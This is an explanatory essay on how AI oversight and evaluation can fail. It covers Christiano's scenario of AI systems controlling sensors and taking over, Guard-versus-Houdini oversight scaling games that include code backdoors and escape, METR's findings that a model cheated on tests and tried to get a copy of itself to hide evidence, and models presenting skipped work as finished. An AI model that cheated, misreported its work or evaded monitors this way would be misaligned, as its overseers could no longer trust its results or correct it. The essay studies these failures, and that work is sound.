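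At first the AI systems' failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it. People respond sensibly by penalising any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors and watching the city by satellite. The systems then learn to avoid anything that would ever lead to a report of trouble.

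Meanwhile, machines build most of the new sensors, and people understand less and less of what the sensors measure. Everything goes well for a long time, until the system for detecting problems fails completely and no report shows it. AI systems seize the sensors and data centres and stop anyone who tries to intervene. The records show a perfect world even though people are dead or powerless.

The mechanism is selection. Suppose a system can choose between 1,000 plans that look good on the first day. Of these, 900 are good, 90 visibly fail within a week, nine more visibly fail within a year, and one fails with no visible sign. Waiting a week before approving a plan cuts the share of bad plans from 10% to 1.1%, and waiting a year cuts it to 0.1%. This makes picking at random from the remaining plans much safer. But even good plans have small problems that show up in the reports. If the remaining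 bad plan works by controlling the reports, it will have no visible problems, and a planner that searches for the best-looking record will choose it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* also warns that improving and hardening measurements step by step could produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity.

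Alignment is somewhat harder in the story than Christiano expects it to be, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He expects people to have more time to solve the problem than they do in the story, and to make much more progress.

A reader asked Christiano why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a large reward for exposing the plan to seize the sensors. Christiano agreed that developers would train systems to do this if people could follow the explanation. The story therefore depends on a plan that doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out all its flaws. He accepts that this is one way the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. In the story, people do train watchdogs to raise the alarm, but the watchdogs learn to produce frightening stories whether or not there is danger, and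 people stop listening.

Other readers thought something else would go wrong first, such as a war, a flood of AI-written propaganda, or a careless developer building a system that doesn't try to look good. These are objections to the story as a forecast, and they give little reason to worry less.

People in the story already learn from every failure they see, as engineers do when a bridge falls down, so the remaining failures are the ones they can't see. To reject the story, we need a reason to think that invisible failures are too hard to bring about, or that real success is usually easier. In the vault, for instance, locking the door may be easier than deceiving a hundred cameras. With enough independent sensors, this could remain true for a long time, but not if the AI system builds the sensors.

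### Overseers that are weaker than what they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each model gets an Elo rating for each role, as chess players do. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

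1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected three phases. Models too weak to play a game would all do equally badly. Above some level of ability, ratings would rise in a straight line, then level off once models played as well as possible. A tic-tac-toe player that never makes a mistake, for example, gains nothing from being cleverer. Programs written by language models for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

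Engels and colleagues then ran four games that resemble oversight.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Survive the votes of five villagers who don't know who the killer is | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
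| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful behaviour in a program that passes its tests | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a role-play | Monitors improve, escapers hardly do | 9.4% |

When one model is 400 points ahead of another in general ability, people would prefer its answers about ten times out of eleven. A judge who tosses a coin would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less impressive than it looks.

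The percentages assume that developers use the best number of steps in *nested* oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that, at equal general ability, the Guard is 500 points better at the game than the Houdini, and that both gain one point at the game for each point of general ability. If the developers want to oversee a model 1,000 points above their trusted one, Engels and colleagues' formula gives these chances of success.

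| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that they all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |

Each smaller step is safer, but every added step is another chance to fail. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step works best, though even that will probably fail.

In all four games, the estimated success of oversight falls as the gap in general ability between the overseers (Guards) and the AIs they oversee (Houdinis) grows. Oversight could still improve as AI improves, because the Guards can improve too. In three of the games, the Guards gained more from extra ability than the Houdinis did, so Guards that kept pace would do better over time.

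Backdoor Code is the exception, and it is the game most like reviewing an AI system's real work. However, more capable Houdinis won it more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable Houdinis were no more likely to get past the Guard. The result is therefore only weak evidence that hiding flaws gets easier as models become more capable.

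The estimates for nested oversight are extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues played games with only one step of oversight and assumed the fitted lines continue. The models attacked because their prompts told them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In the wargames, another model narrated the events and decided whether the AI had escaped.

Even if the gap never grows, the risk adds up over time. By a formula from Engels and colleagues, a 1% chance each month of permanently losing control would leave a 50% chance of still having it after just under six years.

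### Three time horizons for one model

Engels and colleagues instructed their models to get around oversight, but evaluators at METR saw a model break the rules without such an instruction. METR rates AI systems by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same agent setup.

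METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How the cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
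| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have gotten a figure 24 times higher than METR's usual method gives. But 11.3 hours isn't the true value either, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how much a model cheats.

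Discarding the cheating attempts did the most damage where evaluators most needed data, leaving none for several of the informative long tasks. This fits the idea that evaluation gets harder as tasks get longer, though results from one model on one set of tasks aren't enough to establish a trend.

METR caught the cheating it counted, so this is evidence of a gap that evaluators can partly close by checking how a model got its score. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported similar behaviour in its own use of the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR would be more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

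If developers change an AI system's training and then find fewer cases of deception, the system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong seemed unusually clean while testers caught many of his rivals using drugs, but investigators later found that he had run a sophisticated doping programme.

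The testing group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not mention it.

### Work that looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes a behavior that is harder to define than cheating on a test with hidden answers. When he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, difficult projects, the models often skipped parts of the work, usually the trickier parts where nobody would immediately notice, and then presented a long list of what they had done. If he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered right away that they hadn't.

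Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*. He saw it mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. He thinks AI systems' ability to make their work seem good is improving faster than their ability to do it well. If he is right, the gap is widening on those tasks.

Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but these reviewers were often easy to fool. Sometimes a write-up led a reviewer to judge the work sound even though its instructions were to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had taken place. The reviewers' scores could also be a poor measure of progress, because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less.

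These are the impressions of one researcher, Greenblatt, who says his way of using the models makes such problems more common and more visible. He guesses that training rewarded the models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work. A reader of Redwood Research's post asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples, it's unclear how much of the problem is misalignment rather than lack of ability.

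One way to measure apparent success is to score the same work on two tests, one that is easy to game and one that isn't. Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant to improve a spam filter that gets 70% of a set of test messages right and 69% of a fresh set that the assistant never sees. The assistant copies some of the test messages into the filter's instructions. The filter's score then rises by 20 points on the test messages, to 90%, but by only three points on the fresh ones, to 72%, so only three points of the apparent improvement are real.

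How much the difference between the filter's scores on the test messages and on fresh ones changed matters more than its size. If the test messages had just been easier, the filter would have scored higher on them before the assistant did anything. The difference grew from 1 point to 18 while the assistant was working, which indicates that its changes exploited the test. This doesn't show that the assistant meant to mislead anyone.

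Farquhar and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by running their agents' programs on better tests that the agents had never seen. This is possible only when a better test is available. A few hundred new messages are enough to test a filter, but nobody knows how to write a better test for a long-term research strategy.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Evaluators also misjudge harder work when nobody is trying to mislead them. The research group Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

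The models did not cause these errors. Their scores rose after the corrections, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. The old scores had therefore tended to understate the models' ability, whereas cheating leads evaluators to overrate it. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, so the errors mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best.

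The hardest problems didn't clearly have more errors than the others. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the hardest (38%), according to a tally on systems-analysis.ru, which is not an especially strong source, though its totals match Epoch's. But Epoch removed seven of the hardest problems altogether (14%), compared with fewer than 2% of the others, perhaps because their errors were harder to fix.

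The FrontierMath problems have definite answers, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that has no answer key. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and additional credit for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

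They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging their hardware setup and running hundreds of experiments. They had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, weak tests and drew sweeping conclusions from the failures. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in much the same ways.

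The evaluators had no difficulty recognising bad research, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to mislead them. The agents gave up their more impressive claims when the results didn't support them. This is evidence against the idea that long, open-ended work from an AI system must fool its evaluators. But these evaluators had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach, although the papers' faults went well beyond a difference of approach.

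Ordinary reviewers are much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers from its system has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Anyone who hears only about the acceptance will overrate the system, even if no paper was designed to trick reviewers and no reviewer was biased.

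AI reviewers didn't solve the problem either. The reviewing agent that Kirgis and colleagues provided never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors. Since both papers deserved rejection, we can't tell whether this agent recognises quality or rejects everything. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

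### Hard tasks that are easy to check

Some extremely difficult work is easy to check. In September 2026, Epoch AI released 68 significant mathematics problems, associated with Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved as of August. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each problem is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

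Lean does the equivalent of inspecting all 2,000 places in the earlier example and every connection between them. A proof ten times longer takes more computing time to check, but a false step is no more likely to get through, even if the author tries to hide it. People don't have to understand the proof for this to work.

People who use Lean to check proofs still have to make sure that the Lean version of a problem matches the one they intended. If a problem is about positive numbers and somebody forgets to exclude zero, a system might solve the wrong problem in one line. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and people can check it once and use it for every attempt. The remaining gap therefore depends much more on how hard the problem is to state than on how hard it is to solve.

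Research with a measurable target has a similar advantage. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents, for example, had a scoring server. Kirgis and colleagues list other examples, including one in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and reportedly beat the human record used for comparison. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt called AI research and development "pretty verifiable" because AI systems can keep trying things and improve on various metrics.

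A checkable metric can still fail to measure what it was meant to. Wen and colleagues' agents, for example, scored well on mathematics by noticing which answer was most common. The researchers could find this shortcut by looking at the agents' method, but shortcuts are much harder to spot when people disagree about what a good result looks like.

In his April 2026 post, Greenblatt expected that difference to last. He gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced on tasks as hard to check as his and as hard relative to the models' abilities. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking isn't much easier than doing the work. He expects that, by default, people will hand over nearly all safety research to AI systems once those systems are capable enough, and much of that research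 involves such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores.
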